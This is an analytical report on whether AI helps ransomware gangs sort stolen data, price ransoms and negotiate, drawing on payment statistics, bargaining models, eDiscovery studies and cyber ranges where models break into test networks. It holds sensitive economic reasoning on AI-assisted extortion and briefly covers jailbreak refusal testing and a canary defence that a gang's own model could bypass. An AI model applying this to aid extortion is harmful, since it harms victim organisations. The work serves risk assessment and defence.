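Raz and colleagues estimated that one complete run would cost about $0.70 through a commercial service. A run used 23,000 tokens, the small chunks of text for which AI companies charge, so the price was about $30 per million tokens. By late 2026 OpenAI was charging $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, so the same run would cost between 5 and 23 cents.

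But a few hundred file names contain very little text, and a gang that wants a model to read documents has to pay for far more. If 1% of the 395 gigabytes stolen from ZircoDATA was text, a model would have to read roughly a billion tokens, at about four characters per token. The table uses OpenAI's prices and the price in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), which announced a cheap model for high-volume work.

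| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $10,000 |

Generating the model's answers and reading scanned pages would cost extra. But $10,000 is only 2.5% of the $400,000 that tinker's Canadian victim paid Black Basta, and a gang could reduce the cost by discarding system files first. Price is therefore unlikely to stop a gang from using AI to sort a company's data.

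The cheapest models cost about as much per token as they did in 2025. *State of AI API Pricing* (2026), a survey of list prices, gives $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, the two models that searched the Enron emails for $60 to $100. Cheap models can now do more, though. Carlini and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o mini was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

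Lower prices could matter most for finding secrets like the affair. Judging by the cost of the password search, the Enron emails contain roughly 600 million tokens. Processing them all with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $60, or $120 at OpenAI's higher rate for long inputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost several thousand dollars. If Luna can make the same inference, searching one employee's mail for secrets would cost less than a dollar. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a current model.

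### Sorting tests since 2025

Defenders have since tried AI triage on a real leak. *Ransomware Leak Collection & Analysis* (Gautam, 2026) describes how an analyst used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on 1.7 terabytes of compressed files that the Cl0p gang had taken from the electronics company Logitech. The agent unpacked archives, identified their contents, listed the outside organisations whose email addresses appeared, and looked for sensitive company documents. The analyst spent less than 30 minutes at the keyboard, whereas Gautam says a leak of more than a terabyte used to take days of partly manual work.

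The half hour doesn't include the time the agent spent working alone, and no one sorted the same files by hand for comparison. Gautam doesn't measure precision or recall. He warns that models can skip crucial details, invent file paths and mark a blank template as highly sensitive because of its column headings. He recommends that a person check every finding against the original file, which would take more than 30 minutes if there were many findings.

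Lawyers have measured a similar task much more carefully. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a large collection for documents relevant to the case. The law firm Redgrave tested a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry and checked the results against an expert's judgments of a random sample of 1,000. The tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents (its recall), and 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant (its precision). An older machine-learning system, with junior lawyers making the final choice, had a recall of 64.4% and a precision of 39.2%.

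Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the results and found that this comparison was unfair, because the lawyers had filtered only the older system's choices. When the lawyers filtered both systems' choices, recall was 64% for the older system and 59.5% for the AI tool. Without any filtering, recall was 97.2% for the older system and 88% for the AI tool. Cormack and Grossman also trained another conventional program on 2,000 documents that the junior lawyers had labelled. It matched the AI tool and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, once the documents were in a suitable format.

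A gang could therefore sort documents well without a language model, but somebody would first have to read and label 2,000 of them. With a language model, the gang only has to describe what to look for. For a gang that steals from a different kind of company every week, skipping the labeling may matter more than any gain in accuracy.

The study also shows how hard it is to establish which documents are relevant. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers had accepted. People would probably disagree even more about which documents could damage a company. Raz and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the files, but the planted files were rather obvious.

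Newer models don't necessarily find more relevant documents. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tested models released between May and September 2026 on choosing relevant studies for a research review, from 1,993 records of which 280 were relevant. Among Google's Gemini Flash models, recall (the share of relevant records selected) fell from 93.2% for version 3.5 to 88.9% for version 3.8, while the two newest versions had the highest precision (the share of selected records that were relevant), at 65.6% and 72.2%. Telling version 3.8 to include more doubtful records raised its recall to 97.5% but cut its precision to 38.9%. At any given recall, the newer models were no more precise than an older one. The 2025 results on stolen data may therefore be less out of date than the age of the models suggests, at least for simple sorting.

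A gang that wants privacy can also sort files on its own computers. Dobrovolskyi (2026) built an open-source system for companies that don't want to upload sensitive documents to a cloud service, and reports that its local model classified documents with 95.0% accuracy and raised few false alarms on harmless ones. Accuracy, the share of all items that a model labels correctly, can be misleading when most files are harmless. If 95% of a company's files were harmless, a program that called every file harmless would also be 95% accurate, but its recall would be zero.

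Two other 2026 experiments used AI-driven malware but didn't test how well it sorts stolen data. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) rebuilt an attack like Ransomware 3.0 to test a defence that hides markers in a company's documents, so that an AI service can recognise the text when an attacker submits it. An undefended attack ran for 177 seconds, and the markers blocked the later phases in both defended runs. A gang running its own model could presumably leave out the check.

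Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested models small enough that malware might one day contain them. Within five attempts, the best model always produced working code to list a computer's directories. Sorting stolen data would start with such a listing, but the researchers didn't ask the models to judge what the directories contained. The models' other task was to write a backdoor, which belongs to the intrusion phase.

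### Persuasion, bargaining and price

Donation appeals are the closest equivalent to ransom notes that experiments have measured. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments in which people read donation appeals and could give money. In both, appeals written by language models raised slightly more than appeals written by people. The models' appeals used more elaborate vocabulary and more emotional and moral language, but it is unclear whether this explains the result.

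This makes it plausible that a model can write a threat at least as well as a typical gang member, but it is little evidence about whether the threat would bring in more money. Someone considering a charity donation decides alone and risks little, while a company deciding whether to pay a gang can consult lawyers, an insurer and perhaps a professional negotiator. No experiment appears to have tested human and AI threats on people in that position, even in a simulation.

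Researchers have tested automated bargaining far more, but on ordinary business deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models over supply contracts. Before a company could rely on the weaker models, they needed an automatic check that a deal was profitable, while the stronger ones needed lighter monitoring. A weak model negotiating for a gang might accept far too small a ransom.

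Ransom talks differ from these negotiations in ways that could matter a lot. The victim is usually a person, who may stall for time or have no intention of paying. A supplier's production costs set a minimum price, but a gang that has already stolen the data gains from almost any payment, unless a low one encourages later victims to hold out. Cerutti, Giacomin and Loreggia (2026) note that only a few empirical studies have examined real ransomware negotiations, so researchers have little to base a realistic test on.

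In the absence of experiments, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected expert estimates of how much AI would help criminals at each stage of an attack. For extortion, the experts expected a "minimal to marginal" effect at every level of AI ability they considered. They reasoned that payment depends mainly on the victim's money, backups, insurance and policies, none of which a better-written message can change. They also thought ransomware affiliates already had adequate skills and templates that worked.

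The argument is stronger for messaging than for data triage and ransom pricing, because a gang that finds a victim's insurance policy learns how much the victim can pay, as LockBit did in one case. The experts allowed for marginal gains from researching and profiling victims. But they relied on models' results on technical tasks, which they said had little to do with the social skills that extortion requires.

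## Payment records and economic models

The experts who expected AI to add little to extortion were mainly considering whether a victim would pay. A gang's income also depends on how much each victim pays and how many victims the gang can handle. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a security flaw and building a way to exploit it.

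For extortion, it helps to split the profit per victim into the share of victims who pay and the average payment:

profit = (victims handled × share who pay × average payment) − costs

The part in brackets is the gang's takings. Suppose a gang handles 100 victims and 20% of them pay an average of $400,000, for a total of $8 million. The gang could double this to $16 million by handling 200 victims, or by getting 30% of the original 100 to pay an average of about $533,000.

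Breaking into more companies raises a gang's income only if its staff have time to research each victim, write to it and negotiate. If they can manage only 100 victims, breaching 200 brings in the same $8 million as breaching 100. Conti, whose negotiators were overloaded, may have been close to this limit. AI could therefore raise a gang's income without making its threats more persuasive. If software let the same staff handle 200 victims, income would double, provided the average income per victim stayed the same.

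Attackers need to spend little effort on many victims. *Inside LockBit*, by Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, studies a leaked database from the gang's control panel. The database held 208 negotiation chats, many with no message from the victim. In the 51 chats the paper analyses, the attackers kept to a recurring script. Sending a script takes almost no effort, so an AI model would save the most time on victims who reply and argue. It might also help beginners go beyond the script, and the database labelled 62 of its 75 users as newbies.

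AI triage costs little compared with these sums. Reading a billion tokens of stolen files with a model costs between $100 and $10,000, while each victim in the example brings in $80,000 on average. At $10,000 per victim, triage breaks even if it raises the share who pay from 20% to 22.5%, and at $100 it breaks even if it produces one extra payment of $400,000 for every 4,000 victims.

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals once had to choose between attacking many victims and tailoring the attack to each one, because tailoring took human effort. They expect language models to let criminals do both, which in the formula would raise the payment per victim without reducing the number of victims.

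### How much a victim would pay

A victim's willingness to pay is the most it would pay to avoid the consequences of refusing. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models ransom talks as a bargaining game in which the most a gang can get is the smaller of two amounts: the value of the data to the victim and the largest sum the victim can afford. A clinic that would lose $5 million but can raise only $1 million has a limit of $1 million. A rich company that values its stolen files at $50,000 has a limit of $50,000.

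How much a company values keeping its files private is harder to find out than its cash balance, because it depends on the company's customers, its regulators and how likely its directors are to panic.

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices according to what each would pay. Suppose four victims would pay at most $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000. A gang that demands the same amount from all of them and refuses to negotiate can make at most $800,000, either from one victim at the highest price or from two at $400,000 each. A gang that knows each victim's limit can collect $1.5 million. Gangs that set demands as a percentage of revenue already get some of this extra money, so AI pricing would add only what they gain from estimating victims' limits more accurately than they can with ZoomInfo's revenue figures.

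A gang that demands more than the victim is willing to pay can lose the whole payment, which is one reason gangs haggle. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the two sides take turns making offers. The gang doesn't know the most the victim would pay, and the victim doesn't know the least the gang would accept. Both have a reason to hide their limits, and the uncertainty can prolong the talks.

Zhang and colleagues also summarise two earlier models that bear directly on triage. Meurs and colleagues studied double extortion and found that attackers who don't know how much a victim values its data expect to earn less and so demand less. They demand more if the victim reveals that its data is valuable. This is the clearest theoretical case for having an AI model read the files before setting a ransom. Cartwright and colleagues found that a gang gains bargaining power if victims believe it is ready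 to do damage even when that earns it nothing, and that it will return their files once they pay, but reading the files does little to create either belief.

The victim's trust matters even more when a gang has stolen data without encrypting it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a rational victim never pays a gang that has no reputation to protect. A victim of encryption can test whether the key works, but nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. A law firm raised this problem while negotiating with the Silent Ransom Group, a data-only extortion gang, in messages that leaked in October 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* that the firm had authorised $1 million but wanted proof that the gang would destroy every copy. The firm pointed out that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who paid.

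Triage is worth less to a gang when victims doubt that paying will prevent a leak. As a rough example, if a leak would cost a company $2 million and paying would cut the chance of a leak from 100% to 50%, paying is worth up to $1 million. If paying would cut the chance only to 90%, it is worth up to $200,000. A model that finds more damaging data raises the cost of a leak, but it can't make the gang's promise more believable.

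The model also fits encryption better than data theft because Zhang and colleagues assume that encrypted files lose value to the victim as the shutdown goes on. If a factory expects to lose $100,000 a day for 20 days, recovering its files at once saves $2 million, but recovering them on day ten saves only $1 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle quickly. Data theft doesn't cause this daily loss, so a gang that only steals data has to create urgency with deadlines and countdown timers.

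### A negotiator who sold his clients' limits

A criminal case in Florida is a rare example of a gang knowing its victims' limits. Angelo Martino negotiated for ransomware victims at a company called DigitalMint. From April 2023, he secretly told the BlackCat gang about five clients' insurance limits and negotiating positions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. BlackCat paid him for the information. He received a 70-month sentence in July 2026, according to *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* (Holt, 2026).

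All five clients paid. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator pleads guilty to extortion scheme* puts the total at $75.3 million. A nonprofit paid nearly $26.8 million, a financial company nearly $25.7 million and a hospitality company nearly $16.5 million. The other two paid $6.1 million and $213,000.

In the hospitality case, Martino told BlackCat to keep rejecting the company's offers until he learned the most it would pay. He then offered $1 million in the chat that his employer and client could see. His accomplice turned it down, replying that "we know how much you can pay" and that the gang also knew about the insurance.

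Nobody knows what any of the five would have paid an uninformed gang, so the difference between the $1 million offer and the $16.5 million ransom does not measure the effect of the leak. The $1 million was an early offer, made by a man working for the other side, and the company might have gone much higher anyway. The ransom also paid for a decryption key, in addition to a promise not to publish the company's data.

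BlackCat's payments to Martino are better evidence that the information had value, because the criminals gave up part of their income to get it. Authorities seized $10 million in assets from him, equal to about 13% of what the five clients paid. Some of those assets may have come from attacks he carried out with two other men, including one that brought in about $1.2 million.

A model reading stolen files could find some of what Martino sold. A company's insurance policy is in its records before the attack, and LockBit used one to raise a demand. But the board doesn't decide how much to offer until after the attack, usually in private talks with lawyers and insurers. An attacker would need continuing access to the company's email, or someone like Martino, to learn the amount.

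### What victims pay now

Coveware, which negotiates for victims and publishes figures from its own cases, has recorded large swings in ransom payments. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, those for the fourth quarter from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and the latest from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The amounts for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated from the percentage changes Coveware reported a quarter later.

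| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | about $681,000 | about $300,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom payment nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes this to a few very large payments, mainly from law firms that the Silent Ransom Group had stolen from. The median better describes a typical payment, but the profit formula should use the average because a gang's profit depends on the total it collects, including rare large payments.

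The share of victims who pay has been falling for years. It was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, when 15% of victims in data-only cases paid. It rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment. Coveware considers the rise normal variation.

Gangs don't necessarily earn less per victim when a smaller share of victims pay. Multiplying the share who paid by the average payment gives about $87,000 per Coveware case in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly $205,000 a year later. For GuidePoint's cases, the same calculation gives a fall from $120,000 to about $66,000. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that half of GuidePoint's 18 clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, at an average of $240,000, and about six of 29 paid a year later,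 at an average of $321,000. With so few payments in a quarter, one client's decision can change the result.

Payments recorded on public cryptocurrency ledgers cover far more victims. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025. The total fell by 8% while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%. About 28% of victims paid, a record low.

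Surveys find higher payment rates. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%. That figure excludes victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, the group Coveware finds least willing to pay. The difference suggests that encryption still puts more pressure on victims than even a well-informed threat to publish.

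### When more victims bring in less

The Cl0p gang has several times tried the strategy of adding victims. It buys an unknown flaw in software that many companies use, steals data from as many of them as possible and then tries to extort each one. Coveware used the cases it handled to estimate how many victims paid in each campaign.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share who paid |
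|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |

If these estimates are right, 20 to 30 organisations paid after GoAnywhere and 50 to 75 after MOVEit. Cl0p affected about 20 times as many organisations with MOVEit as with GoAnywhere, but received only about two and a half times as many payments. MOVEit still had the most payers, so adding victims did bring in some more payments, but Cl0p seems to have received none after Cleo.

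Coveware says the data stolen through Cleo wasn't very sensitive, which suggests that the gang needed more sensitive files. But Cl0p's 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software weakens that explanation. The files were often sensitive, and most victims couldn't work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, so a gang that could tell them should have had a strong position. Yet the campaign was one of Cl0p's least successful. Coveware thinks this is because companies had learned that paying doesn't remove their duty to report a breach, prevent lawsuits or stop criminals from keeping the data. Coveware doesn't say how carefully Cl0p read the Oracle files, so a gang that sorted them better might have done somewhat better.

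The kind of data stolen still matters, because an AI model can only find the most damaging file among those the gang took. Hinton reports that the payments GuidePoint can trace to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026, whereas GuidePoint has confirmed no payments from Cl0p's latest campaign, in which the gang named about 71 victims. Cl0p had taken mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a company than customers' personal details do.

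Qilin, a gang that encrypts, shows the same weakness. GuidePoint Security found that Qilin listed 326 victims on its leak site in the first half of 2025 and 659 in the first half of 2026. Between those periods, the number of known payments it received fell from 65 to 43, and its takings fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. Leak-site counts can't give a true payment rate, but Qilin's income clearly didn't double along with its listed victims.

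GuidePoint suspects that many of Qilin's attacks didn't do enough damage to make victims pay. In its experience, victims now pay mostly when the attacker has destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover. AI used for hacking could therefore raise the share of victims who pay, as well as the number of victims, even if it never analyzes the stolen data. For example, an agent might find a company's backup servers, as one of Aur0ra's did, and the attacker could then destroy them.

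GuidePoint counted 78 payments to Akira, another ransomware gang, totalling over $42 million in the first half of 2025, and 39 totalling $8.7 million in the first half of 2026. It links the decline to the end of a campaign against SonicWall devices, which companies use for remote access. Akira had collected login details through a flaw in 2024 and kept using them well into 2025, even against companies that had since fixed the flaw. GuidePoint found no similar campaign by Akira in 2026 and concludes that access to victims' networks determines how much gangs collect in the short term.

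The loss of access explains the fall in the number of payments better than the fall in their average size. The 39 payments brought in $8.7 million, an average of about $223,000. At the earlier average of about $538,000, they would have brought in about $21 million. (GuidePoint prints the earlier average as $413,000, but that is also its figure for Qilin and doesn't match Akira's totals.) The SonicWall campaign may have reached richer companies, or Akira's victims may have become harder to pressure into large payments. GuidePoint's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

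Unlike Cl0p, the Silent Ransom Group targeted a small number of law firms. It allegedly extorted $207 million from 27 firms in six months (Paganini, 2026, *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*), or about $7.7 million per firm. If 20% of victims paid an average of $400,000, a gang would need nearly 2,600 victims to earn $207 million. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims across all gangs in the third quarter of 2026.

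The claimed total is somewhat suspect because it equals a quarter of everything Chainalysis traced in 2025. Martin reports a similar sum from the gang's leaked records but couldn't verify it. However, Chainalysis connected some of the cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group, and Coveware independently saw large payments from law firms.

The leaked records also show hard bargaining. The gang tracked its victims like sales leads, through stages called "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold". One victim opened with $100,000, which the gang mocked as missing a zero. The recorded amounts then rose to $500,000, $1.5 million and, after several more steps, $6 million. The gang relied on phone calls, impostors sent into offices and data that lawyers have a professional duty to protect. The published accounts don't mention AI in the negotiations, but they suggest that a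 gang can make a great deal of money by raising the payment per victim if it picks the right victims.

### Is access the bottleneck?

A RUSI commentary argues that so many organisations have poor security that ransomware gangs have an effectively unlimited supply of possible victims, so breaking into companies isn't what limits their business. It points to signs that Cl0p struggled to manage the volume of victims from its MOVEit attack. On this view, AI that finds more software flaws won't greatly increase the number of victims.

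The low price of access supports RUSI's view. SANS reports a Chainalysis finding that sellers offered access to a victim for about $671 on average in 2025. If access were the main thing holding gangs back, they would presumably bid the price up towards the roughly $80,000 a victim might bring in. But the average includes many small companies that no experienced gang wants. Access to hundreds of companies at once, like Akira had, is much scarcer, which may explain how RUSI and GuidePoint can both be right.

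Gangs also act as though more victims would help them. INC and Lynx, the gangs linked to FortiBleed, seem to be seeking more access because fewer victims pay. Hinton describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against popular print-management software and compromised systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries. GuidePoint expects such agents to endanger companies that were once too small to be worth a criminal's time.

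That prediction depends on someone carrying out the extortion. If one negotiator spent three days on each of those 395 organisations, the work would take more than three years. A small company that might pay $20,000 isn't worth three days of a negotiator's time, but it could be worth a few dollars of AI use. AI for hacking may therefore make AI for extortion more valuable, because it creates more victims than people can handle.

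Gangs differ in which victims they pursue. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, Coveware observed that Akira and similar gangs asked mid-sized companies for smaller sums and got paid slightly more often than average, while others pursued only large enterprises that could afford a big ransom. A language model could plausibly help with both approaches, either by handling many victims at low cost or by providing close knowledge of a few.

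RUSI also argues that most criminals stick with what works and innovate only to raise profits or restore them after a fall. It cites a separate study to support its view that most aren't innovative. It attributes ransomware's rise largely to changes in business methods, two of which belong to the extortion phase. Gangs began tailoring the data they stole and their opening demands to each victim, and they built brands that victims would trust in a negotiation.

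RUSI uses this history to argue that AI agents won't spread widely unless existing methods become much less profitable. The payment records suggest this is starting to happen. Total ransom payments fell in 2025, and Hinton reports that the number of active groups rose from 76 to a record 112 in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so more gangs are competing for the money. By RUSI's reasoning, they should now be more willing to experiment, but AI is only one thing they could try. Coveware expects some to return to encryption, which has always been better at getting victims to pay.

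### AI's effect on payments

These payment records don't isolate an effect of AI, because Coveware, GuidePoint and Chainalysis don't publish separate results for cases in which a gang used AI to handle the victim's data or negotiations. The best evidence of a group using AI to sort stolen data concerns FulcrumSec, which accounted for 4% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, but Coveware doesn't say how many of FulcrumSec's victims paid.

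Overall payment trends don't show whether AI helps extortion gangs either. Average payments rose as gangs took up AI, but Coveware attributes the biggest jump to the Silent Ransom Group's attacks on law firms. The share of victims who pay fell over the same period, but it could have fallen further without AI, because companies were also improving their backups and learning to distrust criminals' promises.

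Even a large effect would be hard to see in the records of one negotiating firm. If AI raised the share of victims who pay from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 cases in which a gang used AI and another 290 in which it didn't to detect the change under the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in total in the third quarter of 2026.

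## Where cyber benchmarks and ranges stop

Payment records reflect AI's effect on extortion along with everything else that changed in the same months. A test can hold those other factors constant, but it measures only the tasks its designers included. The best-known tests of AI cyber ability end in the intrusion phase, so a model could get full marks without being able to tell sensitive files from trivial ones.

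*Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions, is the clearest case. Many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so the designers added subtasks that give credit for intermediate goals, all of which lead towards the flag. If the flag is in a stolen document, the rest of the document does not affect the score.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 real web application flaws from the US government's vulnerability database, all rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The model gets a running copy of the vulnerable application. In one setting it also gets a description of the flaw. In the other, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), it has to work out the flaw by interacting with the application. In both settings, the model passes by exploiting the application.

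The severity score describes the flaw, not the victim's files, so a flaw rated 9.8 on a server full of public brochures is worth very little to a gang that only steals data.

Even a break-in has been hard to score. Auditors found problems with CVE-Bench's original scoring, and a later version stopped counting an arbitrary file upload as success and counted remote code execution (running commands on the victim's server from outside) instead. Published scores rose from 8% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver*, though the test conditions may have differed.

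Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCyberRange* that tests built on puzzles or single flaws leave out most of a realistic attack. Their benchmark has 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. In the network tasks, the model starts with the address of one machine and tries to gain privileges, recover useful information and spread to other machines. "Useful information" seems to mean whatever helps the attacker get further into the network. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 31.7% of these tasks, or 46.3% with more concrete hints.

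The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, runs the most closely watched ranges. Its two best-documented ranges are The Last Ones, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and Zero Energy, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | What the model starts with | What earns the last point | Triage, pricing or messaging scored? |
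|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench* | A puzzle from a hacking competition | The flag | None |
| *CVE-Bench* | A web application with a critical flaw, sometimes with a description of it | A successful exploit | None |
| AgentCyberRange, network tasks | The address of one machine, sometimes with a network map or hints | Verified progress through the network, such as control of another machine | None |
| The Last Ones | Access to a small, weakly defended company network | Copying sensitive data out of an internal database | None |
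| Zero Energy | A computer with access to a hardened network, but no login details | The password hash of the research domain's administrator | None |

### Results on AISI's ranges

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten.

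These ranges were easier than most real networks in some ways, since nobody was defending them and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find.

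OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and model usage cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

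Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired software as they went. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

There are good reasons not to read the result as a 100% success rate against real companies. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, goes through them:

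- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines.

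The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Some of these differences would help an attacker and others would hinder them.

If the costs on the range carried over to real victims, breaking in with GPT-6.2 Astra would be cheaper than buying access, which criminals sold for about $671 on average in 2025. The router makes it doubtful that they would carry over. The comparison is possible because AISI recorded what each break-in on the range cost, but no equivalent figure exists for turning a break-in into a payment.

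Zero Energy's fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has a separate section for that work. An extortionist would want the research, but the models' only goal was to recover the administrator's password hash for that section, which would let them control its Windows machines. The task didn't include opening files and working out what they were worth. Zorz notes that AISI lists the narrow goal among the test's limitations, and that the test didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

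### Copying data and understanding it

The Last Ones goes a little further into the crime than Zero Energy. AISI's public summary describes the range as running from reconnaissance to full network takeover, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the final objective as copying sensitive data out of an internal database. A model has to find the database, gain read access and move the contents off the network. It doesn't have to judge whether the contents are sensitive, because the designers decided that when they wrote the objective.

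If AISI built a range around the ZircoDATA theft and scored it the same way, a model would earn the last point once the files had left the network, even if it never identified the hospital files among them. FulcrumSec was stuck at about this stage after stealing AI models from Novo Nordisk that it mostly couldn't understand.

Some sorting happens during a break-in. An attacking model may search scripts, emails and shared folders for passwords, as Aur0ra's agents did. This indirectly improves its score on a range, because a password gives it access to the next machine. A model that is good at finding passwords is probably also somewhat better than average at finding embarrassing contracts. But the Enron experiments suggest the two skills are only loosely related, since cheap models could find the passwords but not the affair.

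For a criminal, an extortion attack ends with a payment. Testers often describe their hardest exercises as covering an attack "end to end". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a full attack workflow, including planning and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's smaller challenges cover network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection, none of which deals with getting the victim to pay.

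Ransomware 3.0, the New York University prototype, is one of the few experiments that scored how well a model found sensitive files and also had it write a ransom note.

### Google DeepMind's attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) came close to including the extortion phase. The Google DeepMind team designed its tests by starting from real attacks. It collected more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and sorted them using a seven-stage model of an attack devised by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The model runs from reconnaissance through delivering and installing malware to "actions on objectives", where attackers carry out their goal. Everything an extortionist does after the theft would have to fit in that last stage.

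The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers a lot of time, money or skill. They used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs. They aimed to track AI's effect the way economists track inflation, by pricing a "basket" of typical attacks and seeing how far AI lowers the price. Data triage would suit this method well. If a gang once needed a week to sort a victim's files and now needs an afternoon, the time saved should count as a reduction in the price of the attack.

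Their own evidence supported this too. In a list of how attackers had tried to use AI, the first entry under the last stage is identifying sensitive documents in large data stores. But for that stage they tested automated exfiltration, exfiltration through a web service or the attacker's control channel, and encrypting data and exfiltrating it. All of these involve moving the data, which a model can do without understanding what the data says.

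The choice of seven typical attacks may explain some of this. They are phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of attacking websites. Data extortion isn't among them. Black Basta appears as an example of malware, though the gang also employed an analyst to read its victims' accounts.

DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from a private collection. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge and succeeded if the flag appeared in a command or its output. It solved 11 of the 50. One group of challenges included "artifact prioritization", which Rodriguez and colleagues classify as reconnaissance, although it sounds like triage. They report only a combined success rate of 11% for that skill, research in public sources and network scanning.

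The 11 solved challenges are weak evidence of what current models can do. The framework will stay useful longer, and it can cover the extortion phase, which DeepMind's tests left out.

### Refusal and persuasion tests

Safety testers also check whether a model will refuse to help with a crime. OpenAI tests this for cyberattacks using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

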